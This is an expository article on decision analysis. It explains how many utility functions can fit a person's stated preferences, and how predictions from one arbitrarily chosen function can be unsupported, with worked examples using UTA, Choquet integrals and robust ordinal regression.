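# Unsupported Inferences from an Arbitrarily Chosen Utility Function

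## Utility functions fitted to stated preferences

A utility function gives each option a number, higher for the options a person prefers. In multi-criteria decision analysis, the branch of decision theory for options that differ in several respects, analysts build such functions to help people rent an office, rank job candidates or choose between investment projects. They rarely know all of a person's preferences, so they take a few comparisons the person has made ("I would take this office over that one") and look for a function that reproduces them. Usually many functions do, and they differ on comparisons the person never made. An analyst who uses just one of them to predict the person's other preferences may report a preference that comes from the choice of function rather than from anything the person said.

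The person choosing is called the decision maker, and the options are called alternatives. Each alternative has a level on each of several attributes, which much of the literature calls criteria. For example, an office has a commuting time, a floor area and a monthly rent.

### Representing preferences by numbers

A decision maker strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if she holds x to be at least as good as y but does not hold y to be at least as good as x. She is indifferent between them, written x ∼ y, if she holds each to be at least as good as the other. A utility function U represents her preferences when U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when she holds x to be at least as good as y. Some preferences have no such function. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the two conditions for one to exist when the set of alternatives is finite. She must be able to compare any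 two alternatives, and her comparisons must be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

A utility function fitted to stated preferences represents only the order of those preferences. Doubling or cubing every value leaves the ranking unchanged. U(x) ≥ U(y) means only that x is at least as good as y, and nothing further follows except by transitivity. To say anything about an alternative that the decision maker has never compared with others, the analyst has to assume more structure.

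The usual assumption is the additive model, in which utility is a sum of separate contributions, one per attribute:

$$U(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of alternative x on attribute i, and $u_i$ turns that level into a number. The weighted sum is the special case in which each $u_i$ is a weight times a score. The model assumes independence, which means that if two alternatives have the same level on some attribute, that level must not affect which of them she prefers. Someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates independence, since her preference between the wines depends on the main course. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen attributes (here, "how well the wine suits the food" is missing). But Bouyssou and Pirlot also warn that examples against independence are easy to find.

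### Two kinds of non-uniqueness

Additive utility functions are never unique, but part of the freedom in choosing one is harmless. Multiplying every $u_i$ by the same positive number and adding any constant to each scales the utility of every alternative by the same factor and shifts it by the same total. This leaves all rankings unchanged, including those of alternatives the decision maker has not seen. Analysts remove this freedom by convention, setting the worst level of each attribute to 0 and making the values of the best levels add up to 1.

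The choices that remain after that convention can matter. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this with lengths, where nobody doubts that there is a right answer. Suppose an experimenter has five rods and can lay only some pairs end to end. She finds that each rod is longer than the one before it, from rod 1 up to rod 5. She also finds that rods 1 and 2 together are longer than rod 5, that rods 3 and 4 together are longer still, and that rods 1 and 5 together are the longest of all. She wants to assign the rods numbers that add up correctly. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit every observation, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. The two lists are not the same lengths in different units, because rod 1 is 14 in both while the other rods differ. Her observations do not determine how rods 2 and 3 together compare with rods 1 and 4 together, which she could not test. The first list makes the two combinations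 equal (35 each), while the second makes rods 2 and 3 longer (33 against 32).

More than one utility function can fit a decision maker's preferences, even when she has ranked every available option. For example, if one attribute has levels a, b and c and another has levels d and e, she might rank the six combinations ad ≻ bd ≻ ae ≻ cd ≻ be ≻ ce. An additive function with values 3, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and 3 and 0.5 for d and e, reproduces this ranking. So does a second function that raises the value of b from 1 to 2. Since a and c keep their values, the second function is not a rescaling of the first. The difference doesn't affect how the six combinations are ranked, but it can matter when the second attribute gains a third level. If that level, f, is worth 2 under both functions, bf ranks below ae under the first function and above it under the second.

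A function is compatible if it reproduces every stated preference, and the compatible set consists of all compatible functions of the assumed form. The size of that set depends on the questions the analyst has asked.

### Asking for trade-offs, or inferring them from examples

In direct elicitation, the analyst asks about the model's parameters. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a consultant choosing an office. The analyst asks him what increase in the share of his clients living near the office would exactly offset five extra minutes of commuting. If he answers that a rise from 70% to 78% would, then that rise and the five minutes have equal value. The analyst then asks the same question starting from 78% to find another step of that value, and by repeating this builds a scale for each attribute. The calculation is simpler for a weighted sum. Greco (2018), in *Multiattribute Utility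 Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression*, derives the weights from exchange rates. If one more unit of attribute i is worth k units of attribute j, the weight of i is k times the weight of j. The exchange rates must also be consistent, so the rate from i to j must equal the rate from i to a third attribute times the rate from that attribute to j.

This procedure, if completed, removes the harmful kind of non-uniqueness when the attributes have levels fine enough for exact matches and preferences meet the conditions of the additive model. Under the theorems that Bouyssou and Pirlot collect, only the rescalings then remain free. Completing the procedure is difficult, though. People must judge exact indifference, which they do less firmly than preference, and they must compare invented alternatives, which are harder to picture than real ones. An error in an early answer spreads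 to the later ones. Answers to trade-off questions are also subject to known cognitive biases, and exact matches may not exist where an attribute has only a few levels. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, practitioners seldom seem to use the full procedure. Bouyssou and Pirlot also reject the shortcut of asking which attribute is "more important". In an additive model, the weight of an attribute grows with the distance between its worst and best levels, so the question has no definite answer until someone fixes those levels.

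In indirect elicitation, the decision maker compares some whole alternatives that she knows well, called reference alternatives, and the analyst infers a utility function from her judgements. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) attributes the growing interest in these methods to the smaller mental effort they take. Greco adds in his lecture that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them, a finding he credits to psychologists without citing an experiment. The claim is plausible even without one, since choosing between two offices one has visited is easier than stating an exact exchange rate between minutes and clients. But the easier answers carry less information, because a preference for x over y rules out some functions and usually leaves many others.

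The classic indirect method is UTA (from the French for "additive utilities"), which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982). The decision maker ranks the reference alternatives, with ties allowed. The analyst divides the range of each attribute into equal intervals and assumes that $u_i$ is a straight line within each, so its values at the breakpoints determine the whole curve. With breakpoints at 20 and 40 minutes, a commute of 25 minutes gets three quarters of the value at 20 plus one quarter of the value at 40. Each alternative also receives two error terms, one for overestimation and one for underestimation. A linear program (a routine for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) then finds the breakpoint values that minimise the total error. If the total is zero, at least one additive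 function reproduces the ranking. If it is positive, no additive function with those breakpoints does, and the analyst can add breakpoints, ask the decision maker to reconsider, or accept an approximate fit. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) still starts from UTA's piecewise linear functions and two error terms.

### The compatible set as a polyhedron

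Linear programming works here because every stated preference is a linear constraint on the unknowns. Suppose offices have scores between 0 and 1 for light and for location, and utility is a weighted sum with weight w on light and 1 − w on location. The decision maker prefers an office scoring (0.8, 0.3) to one scoring (0.4, 0.6). Then 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) must exceed 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w), so w must be greater than 3/7, about 0.43. She also prefers (0.5, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.2), so w must also be less than 5/9, about 0.56. Every weight between those limits reproduces both preferences.

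The compatible set is an interval when one weight is free, a polygon when two are, and a polyhedron when more are, meaning a flat-faced region with as many dimensions as there are free parameters. A strict preference removes everything on one side of a flat boundary, while a statement of indifference restricts the set to the boundary itself. Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so analysts require the preferred alternative's utility to exceed the other's by a small positive margin. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) does the same for alternatives with yes-or-no attributes and sets the margin at 1. The size of the margin doesn't matter there because the overall scale of the utilities is free, so any positive gap can be rescaled to 1.

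If two different utility functions are compatible with the stated preferences, infinitely many are. This follows from a property recorded in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024): mixing the parameters of two additive functions in some proportion mixes the utility of every alternative in the same proportion. So if both functions put x above y, every mixture of them does too.

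In practice, the set of compatible functions is often large. An additive model with five attributes and four line segments on each has twenty unknown breakpoint values, and the convention about best levels removes one, leaving nineteen. A strict ranking of eight reference alternatives supplies only seven inequalities between neighbours. Even a much longer list of inequalities would normally narrow the set without reducing it to a single function. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore expect infinitely many compatible functions whenever the ranking can be fitted, except in unusual cases such as answers that happen to match the exact trade-off procedure. The linear program returns one of these functions, and another can give the opposite prediction.

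### Letting criteria interact

Some preferences don't fit any additive model. In *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model*, Mayag and Bouyssou (2019) discuss a standard example in which a dean compares students by their marks in mathematics, statistics and language. Among students strong in mathematics, she prefers marks of 11 in statistics and 9 in language to marks of 13 and 7, but among students weak in mathematics, she prefers 13 in statistics and 7 in language. The mathematics mark is the same within each pair, so it cancels in an additive model, leaving two contradictory inequalities.

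One way to accommodate her is to give weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. A capacity μ assigns each group a weight between 0 and 1, with 0 for the empty group and 1 for all the criteria together, and the weight never falls when the group grows. The weight of a pair need not equal the sum of its members' weights. To obtain the utility of an alternative, the analyst arranges its scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, sets $x_{(0)} = 0$, and computes the Choquet integral:

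$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(x_{(i)} - x_{(i-1)}\right)\, \mu(\{(i), \dots, (n)\})$$

Each rise in score is multiplied by the weight of the group of criteria that reach it.

*A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) gives an example with two criteria, where each criterion alone has weight 0.3 and the two together have weight 1. An alternative with scores 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the level both criteria reach, plus 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the amount by which the second exceeds the first, for a total of 0.38. A balanced alternative with 0.4 on both criteria gets 0.4, while a lopsided one with 0 and 1 gets 0.3. This decision maker likes balance, and no weighted sum could reproduce her ranking. She is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two weights in the sum would have to be equal, and (0.4, 0.4) would then rank below both.

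The weighted sum fails to fit her preferences because its scores are fixed in advance. An additive model that allows nonlinear curves would fit them easily, for instance by giving a score of 0.4 more than half the value of a score of 1. No additive model fits the dean's preferences, whatever curves it uses. The Choquet integral also has limits. It never falls when a single score rises, so it cannot represent the preferences of the diner who switches wines with the main course.

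The capacity determines how the Choquet integral combines criteria. When the weight of every group is the sum of its members' weights, the integral is an ordinary weighted average. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2003) describes the extremes for two equally weighted criteria. An alternative has to do well on both if each criterion's own weight is near 0, but doing well on either is enough if those weights are near 1. Analysts summarise such patterns with an interaction index for each pair of criteria and a Shapley importance for each criterion.

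This flexibility costs parameters. With n criteria there are $2^n$ groups, and only the empty group and the full one have fixed weights, which leaves $2^n - 2$ free values. Most applications therefore use a 2-additive capacity, in which only single criteria and pairs carry separate terms. The term for a pair is the weight of the pair minus the weights of its two members, and the weight of a larger group is the sum of all the single and pair terms inside it. The Choquet integral then takes a simpler form, in which $m_i$ and $m_{ij}$ are those terms:

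$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_i m_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij} \min(x_i, x_j)$$

In the worked case, each single term is 0.3 and the pair term is 0.4, so the scores 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.08, which is 0.38 again. There are n single terms and n(n − 1)/2 pair terms, or n(n + 1)/2 in all. Because the terms must add up to 1, only n(n + 1)/2 − 1 are free. Papers often give the total without subtracting 1, as *RIGA* (2023) does.

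| Criteria | Weighted sum | 2-additive capacity | General capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

For a given set of scores, the Choquet integral is linear in the capacity. Stated preferences are therefore linear constraints again, and the compatible capacities form a polyhedron with up to $2^n - 2$ dimensions for a general capacity. This holds only while the scores stay fixed and share a common scale, because the integral orders scores across criteria, which requires comparing a mark in mathematics with a mark in language. Grabisch and Labreuche obtain this scale by asking the decision maker to name two levels on each criterion, one completely unsatisfactory and one satisfactory. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) describes the common scale as a strong assumption that applied work rarely justifies. Without this assumption,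 the scores and the capacity must be fitted together, so the constraints contain products of unknowns and the compatible set is generally no longer a polyhedron.

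## How one chosen function yields unsupported predictions

An analyst cannot tell from a perfect fit to the stated preferences that a prediction depends on which compatible function they picked. Gilbert and colleagues show how easily such dependence arises, using an example with only three stated preferences.

Each alternative in the example has or lacks four attributes, $a_1$ to $a_4$, as a phone has or lacks a headphone socket. The decision maker has compared only alternatives with a single attribute. She prefers $\{a_4\}$ to $\{a_3\}$, $\{a_3\}$ to $\{a_2\}$ and $\{a_2\}$ to $\{a_1\}$. An additive function needs just one value per attribute here, and the utility of an alternative is the sum of the values of the attributes it has. These two functions, U and V, both fit:

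| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | Utility of $\{a_1, a_4\}$ | Utility of $\{a_2, a_3\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| V | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

An analyst who happens to use U will predict that she prefers $\{a_1, a_4\}$ to $\{a_2, a_3\}$, and one who uses V will predict the opposite, although she has said nothing about either alternative. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that predictions from one specific function can be "only related to this arbitrary choice", not to the observed preferences.

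U and V disagree because the gaps between their values differ. The alternative $\{a_1, a_4\}$ has the higher utility exactly when $a_4$ exceeds $a_3$ by more than $a_2$ exceeds $a_1$. These two gaps are 2 and 1 under U, and 1 and 2 under V. The decision maker has ranked the attributes but has not said how far apart they are. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 also fit her answers, but they make the gaps equal, so the two alternatives tie.

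Gilbert and colleagues cite Bartee (1971) for their conclusion. In *Problem Solving with Ordinal Measurement*, Bartee considered social, political and economic problems whose goals are too abstract to measure. He argued that when nobody can determine how much better one alternative is than another, a numerical model will "fabricate this information". This is true of the gaps between values in U and V, but it would be too strong a claim about numerical models in general. Any list of values has gaps, but many predictions are the same whatever the gaps are. For example, U and V both put $\{a_2, a_4\}$ above $\{a_1, a_3\}$, and so does every other additive function that fits. Bartee proposed a linear program that uses a set of preference relations instead of a numerical score, and he accepted that it might not identify a single best solution.

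Greco and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier indirect methods. They write that when many functions fit, the choice of one or a few is "either arbitrary or left to the DM" (the decision maker). Leaving it to her doesn't help much, because she would have to choose between sets of curves by their shapes, and most people cannot easily see what rankings the shapes imply. The choice is arbitrary in the sense that her answers don't determine it, though an analyst may have their own reason for it, such as preferring functions that satisfy her stated comparisons by a wide margin.

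### Testing a single pair

A prediction is unsupported if two compatible functions disagree about it, but agreement between two proves very little, because another compatible function may disagree. U and V both put $\{a_4\}$ above $\{a_1, a_2\}$, by 5 to 3 and by 5 to 4. The values 3, 4, 5 and 6 also fit her answers, but they put $\{a_4\}$ below $\{a_1, a_2\}$, by 6 to 7. The size of the difference in utility doesn't show whether a prediction is supported either. Under U, the difference between $\{a_4\}$ and $\{a_1, a_2\}$ is 2, while the difference between $\{a_2\}$ and $\{a_1\}$ is only 1, even though she stated the second preference and not the first.

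A reliable test has to cover the whole compatible set. Since that set is a polyhedron, linear programming can do this without listing any functions. For two alternatives x and y, Greco and colleagues compute the smallest and largest possible differences in utility:

$$d(x,y) = \min \,[U(x) - U(y)] \qquad D(x,y) = \max \,[U(x) - U(y)]$$

Here U ranges over all compatible functions. If d is zero or more, every compatible function makes x at least as good as y. If D is zero or less, every compatible function makes y at least as good as x. If d is negative and D is positive, some compatible functions rank x higher and others rank y higher, so any prediction about the pair is unsupported. An analyst needs only the minimisation program, run once in each direction, because D(x, y) equals −d(y, x).

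In the four-attribute example, suppose all the values are positive and add up to 1. The utility of $\{a_1, a_4\}$ minus that of $\{a_2, a_3\}$ can then lie anywhere between −1/3 and 1. It approaches 1 when $a_4$ has almost all the value, and −1/3 when $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ are worth nearly the same and $a_1$ is worth almost nothing. Since the difference can be positive or negative, her answers don't determine which set she prefers. The utility of $\{a_2, a_4\}$ minus that of $\{a_1, a_3\}$ lies between 0 and 1. It gets close to 0 only when $a_1$ is worth nearly as much as $a_2$, and $a_3$ nearly as much as $a_4$. Her strict preferences rule out exact ties between these values, so the difference is always positive.

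When an attribute has many levels, x or y may have a level that appears in none of the stated comparisons. Greco and colleagues add such levels to the linear program as new unknowns. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, show that rounding gives the same answer. To test whether x is at least as good as y, the analyst rounds against x. Where x is better, the analyst counts only the steps between known levels that lie wholly within x's advantage, and where y is better, counts in full every step that y's advantage touches.

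Rounding fails when y's advantage extends beyond every level the decision maker has considered. Suppose she has compared only offices of up to 400 square metres. Then nothing she has said can support a preference for a cheap office of 300 square metres over an expensive one of 500, because the space beyond 400 might be worth any amount to her. A fitted curve will still assign that extra space a value.

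### Support as a sum of stated preferences

The linear program tests whether her answers support a prediction. An equivalent test, called the dual, also shows which answers support it. Belahcene and colleagues prove this equivalence for the additive model.

For yes-or-no attributes, the first step is to write each preference as a row of differences, with +1 for an attribute that only the preferred alternative has, −1 for one that only the other alternative has, and 0 otherwise. An assumption can also have a row.

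| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_3\}$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| $\{a_3\}$ over $\{a_2\}$ | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| $\{a_2\}$ over $\{a_1\}$ | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumption: $a_1$ has positive value | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her answers and the assumption support a new comparison exactly when its row is a sum of these rows, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. For example, the row for $\{a_2, a_4\}$ over $\{a_1, a_3\}$ is (−1, +1, −1, +1), the sum of the rows for $\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_3\}$ and $\{a_2\}$ over $\{a_1\}$. Since $a_4$ is worth more than $a_3$ and $a_2$ is worth more than $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$ together are worth more than $a_1$ and $a_3$ together.

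No such sum exists for $\{a_1, a_4\}$ over $\{a_2, a_3\}$, whose row is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The +1 for $a_4$ can only come from one copy of "$\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_3\}$". That copy already provides the −1 for $a_3$, so the sum cannot include "$\{a_3\}$ over $\{a_2\}$". The −1 for $a_2$ would then require a negative multiple of "$\{a_2\}$ over $\{a_1\}$", which would reverse a preference she stated. The opposite prediction, $\{a_2, a_3\}$ over $\{a_1, a_4\}$, fails at the first step, because its −1 for $a_4$ would require reversing "$\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_3\}$".

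Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, justifies the word "exactly". If the predicted inequality is not a non-negative combination of the given ones, then some assignment of numbers satisfies all the given inequalities but violates the predicted one. That assignment is a compatible utility function that contradicts the prediction.

Some supported predictions are hard to see without this calculation. Belahcene and colleagues describe someone choosing between offices, and the method works there too once each step between neighbouring levels has its own column. Let T be the value of cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 15, G the value of having a gym nearby, S the value of going from 200 to 400 square metres, and C the value of cutting the cost from 12,000 to 5,000. The decision maker's three comparisons come to this:

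$$T + S \ge G + C \qquad C \ge G + S \qquad G + S \ge T$$

Adding the leftmost inequality to twice each of the others and cancelling gives S + C ≥ T + G, so the extra space and the lower cost are together worth at least as much as the shorter commute and the gym.

This settles a choice between two offices that she has never compared with anything. One is 45 minutes away, has no gym, measures 450 square metres and costs 5,000. The other is 15 minutes away, has a gym, measures 180 square metres and costs 12,500. The larger office's advantages in space and cost cover at least the steps S and C, while the smaller one's advantage in commuting falls within T. Every compatible additive function therefore makes the larger office at least as good. An analyst who looked only for a similar stated comparison would find none and might call the prediction a guess.

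### What the answers settle, and what they leave open

Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 alternatives and 120 pairs, few enough to check one by one. The table shows what each ingredient contributes in the example.

| Ingredient | Pairs it adds | Running total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three stated preferences | 3 | 3 | $\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_3\}$ |
| Transitivity | 3 | 6 | $\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_1\}$ |
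| Additive utility | 20 | 26 | $\{a_2, a_4\}$ over $\{a_1, a_3\}$ |
| Positive value for every attribute | 84 | 110 | $\{a_1, a_2\}$ over $\{a_3\}$ with $a_3$ added to the first: $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ over $\{a_3\}$ |
| The choice of one function | 10 | 120 | $\{a_1, a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$ |

The 84 pairs in the fourth row depend on the assumption that every attribute has a positive value, which she never stated. Under that assumption, $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ must beat $\{a_3\}$ because it adds two attributes to the same one. Without it, the values −4, −3, −2 and −1 also fit her three answers, and they rank the alternative with no attributes above all the others. Gilbert and colleagues allow negative values in their model, so there her answers settle only 26 pairs. Assuming positive values is sensible for phone features that an owner can ignore, but riskier for flavours mixed into a frozen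 yogurt, an example from *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023).

The figure of 110 is easy to check with a simple rule that *Fair Allocation with Diminishing Differences* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aziz, 2017) takes from earlier work. The rule compares two alternatives by going down the ranking from $a_4$ to $a_1$ and counting how many attributes each has so far. If one alternative's count is never behind the other's, every additive function with positive values that fits the ranking gives that alternative at least as much utility.

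The ten pairs that fail this test are all trade-offs. In eight of them, the choice is between one attribute and two lower-ranked ones, as in $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$, with the remaining attribute present on both sides or absent from both. The other two are $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ and the original $\{a_1, a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$. U gives a strict preference in six of the ten and a tie in four. The ties are just as unsupported as the preferences, since nothing she said implies indifference.

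The ranking of one open pair can determine the ranking of another. For example, if $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_2, a_3\}$, it must also beat $\{a_1, a_3\}$. In *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan counted the complete rankings without ties that positive additive values can produce. When the order of the single attributes is fixed, four attributes allow 14 rankings of the 16 alternatives, five allow 516, and six allow 124,187.

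When attributes are ranked singly, the share of pairs left open grows quickly with the number of attributes, from 10 of 120 with four attributes to 66 of 496 with five and about a third of 523,776 with ten. Attributes with many levels add more unknowns. Spliet and Tervonen (2014), in *Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements*, studied what can be inferred from comparisons of whole alternatives when the curves can take any shape. They concluded that such inference is unlikely to be useful for decision support by itself. This partly explains why analysts pick a single function, which always gives an answer.

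Another way to get more answers is to state an extra assumption openly. Segal-Halevi and colleagues study how to divide items fairly among people who have only ranked them, and they face the same open comparison between the best and worst of four items and the middle two. They propose assuming that the gap in value between the best item and the next is at least as large as the gap below it, and so on down the ranking. In support, they cite reports that doctors seeking internships care most about getting one of their top choices. U satisfies this assumption and V does not. Under it, $\{a_1, a_4\}$ is at least as good as $\{a_2, a_3\}$, though the other nine pairs stay open. For chores, the researchers assume instead that the gaps are largest at the bottom, which would favour $\{a_2, a_3\}$ here.

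Neither assumption comes from the decision maker's three answers, but an analyst can state either one to her and ask whether it describes her. That is much harder to do with the list 1, 2, 3, 5 alone.

### Unsupported, false, noisy and misspecified

An unsupported prediction can be true. If the decision maker does prefer $\{a_1, a_4\}$ to $\{a_2, a_3\}$, the analyst who used U predicted correctly, but only by luck, because the evidence supported V equally well.

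Segal-Halevi and colleagues' simulations show that conclusions can hold up well even when the assumption behind them fails. They gave two simulated people random values for a set of items and divided the items between them. The method guarantees each person at least half of the total value, by their own valuation, if the differences in value between consecutively ranked items shrink down the ranking. By their formula, both people satisfy that condition in only one of 36 cases with four items, and far more rarely with more items. The division was still almost always fair when there were enough items or the two people's values differed enough.

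Unsupported predictions seem to be less reliable on average. Gilbert and colleagues simulated decision makers who sorted alternatives with five yes-or-no attributes into ordered categories. They compared the predictions of one function, fitted by linear programming, with those shared by all compatible functions. The single function made more predictions, and a smaller share of them were correct. The comparison is somewhat biased against the single function, because a prediction about two alternatives in the same category could never count as correct, even if it matched the utilities that generated the data.

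Making no prediction about a pair is also different from predicting indifference. Gilbert and colleagues (2023) note that a method may make no prediction either because the person has no strict preference or because she has a clear one that her answers don't reveal.

Errors in the answers are a separate problem, and they can make even a supported prediction false. Suppose her true values for $a_1$ to $a_4$ are 3, 1, 5 and 6, but she misspeaks and says that she prefers $\{a_2\}$ to $\{a_1\}$. Her three statements are then the same as before, so every compatible function puts $\{a_2, a_4\}$ above $\{a_1, a_3\}$. But by her true values, $\{a_2, a_4\}$ is worth 7 and $\{a_1, a_3\}$ is worth 8. Asking the same three questions again might catch the error, but the ten open pairs would stay open even if every answer were accurate.

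The model can also be wrong. Gilbert and colleagues describe a decision maker who values the four attributes at 1, 2, 3 and 4, but subtracts 10 whenever $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ occur together. She truthfully gives the same three answers as before about single attributes. Every additive function with positive values that fits these answers ranks $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ above $\{a_1\}$, but she likes $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ least of all 16 alternatives. The model settles 110 pairs and gets 21 of them wrong for her.

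Sometimes such problems show up in the data because no additive function fits. Greco and colleagues list several reasons this may happen: the person's preferences are not additive, she made a mistake, her preferences are unstable, or she is considering an attribute that the analyst left out. But a good fit doesn't rule these out. Additive functions perfectly fit the answers of both the woman who misspoke and the woman with the penalty of 10. Asking the second woman about $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ would reveal the penalty. A model with a term for that combination could then represent her preferences, but it would have one more unknown to estimate from her answers.

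## Picking one function by a stated rule

Analysts who know that many functions fit a decision maker's answers often pick one anyway, and they can have good reason to, because a partial ranking is not enough for every task. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2011), in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression*, note that some decisions require one clear recommendation, or a single score for each alternative. If the phones $\{a_1, a_4\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$ are the only two left in the shop, a method that leaves them unranked doesn't help the decision maker choose.

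An automatic search also needs one function to maximise. Barbati, Greco and Lami (2023), in *A new Ordinal Regression procedure for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, helped the president of a cooperative near Turin decide which facilities to build in an ecovillage, where to put them and when. The president ranked a few feasible plans and used a deck of cards to show how much better one plan was than another. The researchers fitted a Choquet integral to these judgements, and a program searched for plans that scored highly on it. The president then judged the new plans, and the cycle could repeat until one was satisfactory. A poor choice of function does less damage here because the decision maker sees the plans it leads to and can object to them.

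Picking one function also gives people something to discuss. Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022) report in *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* that, in applied work, some users struggle with the idea of infinitely many compatible functions. A decision maker who is shown a single function can look at its curve for commuting time and say that ten extra minutes don't matter that much to her. According to *Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria sorting*, an analyst can present the chosen function alone or beside the results that hold for every compatible function. Presenting both is safer, because the decision maker can then see which predictions depend on which function was picked.

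Finally, an analyst who commits to a rule before seeing its predictions can't pick a function to get the result they want. Without a rule, they could choose a compatible function that ranks their own favourite office first, and its perfect fit to the decision maker's answers would hide what they had done. If there is also a good reason for the rule, the choice isn't arbitrary in the way that a solver's first solution is.

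### Averages, gaps and centres

We can test the rules on the decision maker who gave three answers about single attributes ($\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_3\}$, $\{a_3\}$ over $\{a_2\}$, $\{a_2\}$ over $\{a_1\}$). Suppose the four values are at least 0 and add up to 1. If we ignore the small margins for strict preference, the compatible set is a tetrahedron whose corners, in the order $a_1$ to $a_4$, are (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

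Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos proposed averaging extreme solutions as a follow-up to UTA. For each attribute, the analyst runs one linear program that makes the value of its best level as large as possible and another that makes it as small as possible. With n attributes this gives 2n functions, and their average is also compatible. This method has a weakness, because several functions can share the same extreme. In the example, the smallest possible value of $a_1$ is 0, and three of the four corners have it, so the average depends on which corner the solver returns. Depending on the choice, $\{a_3\}$ either beats $\{a_1, a_2\}$ or ties with it.

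The largest-gap rule picks the function that reproduces the stated preferences as clearly as possible. It maximises the smallest difference in utility between a preferred alternative and the one it beat:

$$\max \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad U(x) - U(y) \ge \delta \ \text{ for every stated } x \succ y$$

Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, took the idea from earlier work and called their version UTAMP1. In the example, the best solution sets $a_1$ to 0 and spaces the others evenly, at δ, 2δ and 3δ. These add up to 6δ, so δ is 1/6 and the values are (0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2). The pairs $\{a_1, a_4\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$ then tie at 1/2 each.

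This solution gives $a_1$ a value of zero, which an analyst may not want. If the lowest value must also exceed zero by the gap δ, the values become δ, 2δ, 3δ and 4δ, or (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The original pair still ties, but $\{a_4\}$, which had tied with $\{a_2, a_3\}$ at 1/2 each, now loses by 0.4 to 0.5. The analyst meant only to change how the rule treats $a_1$, but the change altered a prediction about two alternatives, neither of which contains $a_1$.

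Beuthe and Scannella's second rule, UTAMP2, maximises δ + s, where s is the smallest rise in value between neighbouring levels of any attribute. This stops curves from going flat and tends to make them straight. For yes-or-no attributes, s is the smallest value any attribute has. The four values then add up to at least 4s + 6δ, so raising s takes less of the total than raising δ. The rule therefore sets δ to zero and gives all four attributes a value of 1/4, so the function no longer reflects the preferences she stated. Beuthe and Scannella foresaw such cases and suggested weighting the two terms so that both stay positive.

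Support vector machines, a family of machine-learning methods, also maximise the smallest gap, but they measure it relative to the overall size of the values. They do this by minimising the sum of the squared values while requiring every stated preference to hold by at least 1. If negative values are not allowed, this gives (0, 1, 2, 3), the largest-gap solution on another scale. Allowing negative values gives (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which ranks a phone with none of the four features above one with $a_1$ and $a_2$.

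Other rules select a function from the middle of the compatible set, on the grounds that a function far from every boundary is less likely to be badly wrong and changes less when the decision maker revises an answer. The middle can be defined in several ways. The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set. The centroid is the average of all the functions in the set, which analysts usually approximate by averaging a large random sample. The analytic centre is the function that maximises the product of the slacks, the amounts by which it satisfies each constraint.

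The centroid of the example is the average of its four corners, (3/48, 7/48, 13/48, 25/48). It ranks $\{a_1, a_4\}$ well above $\{a_2, a_3\}$, by 0.583 to 0.417. Like any average over the compatible set, this result depends partly on how the analyst scaled the utilities.

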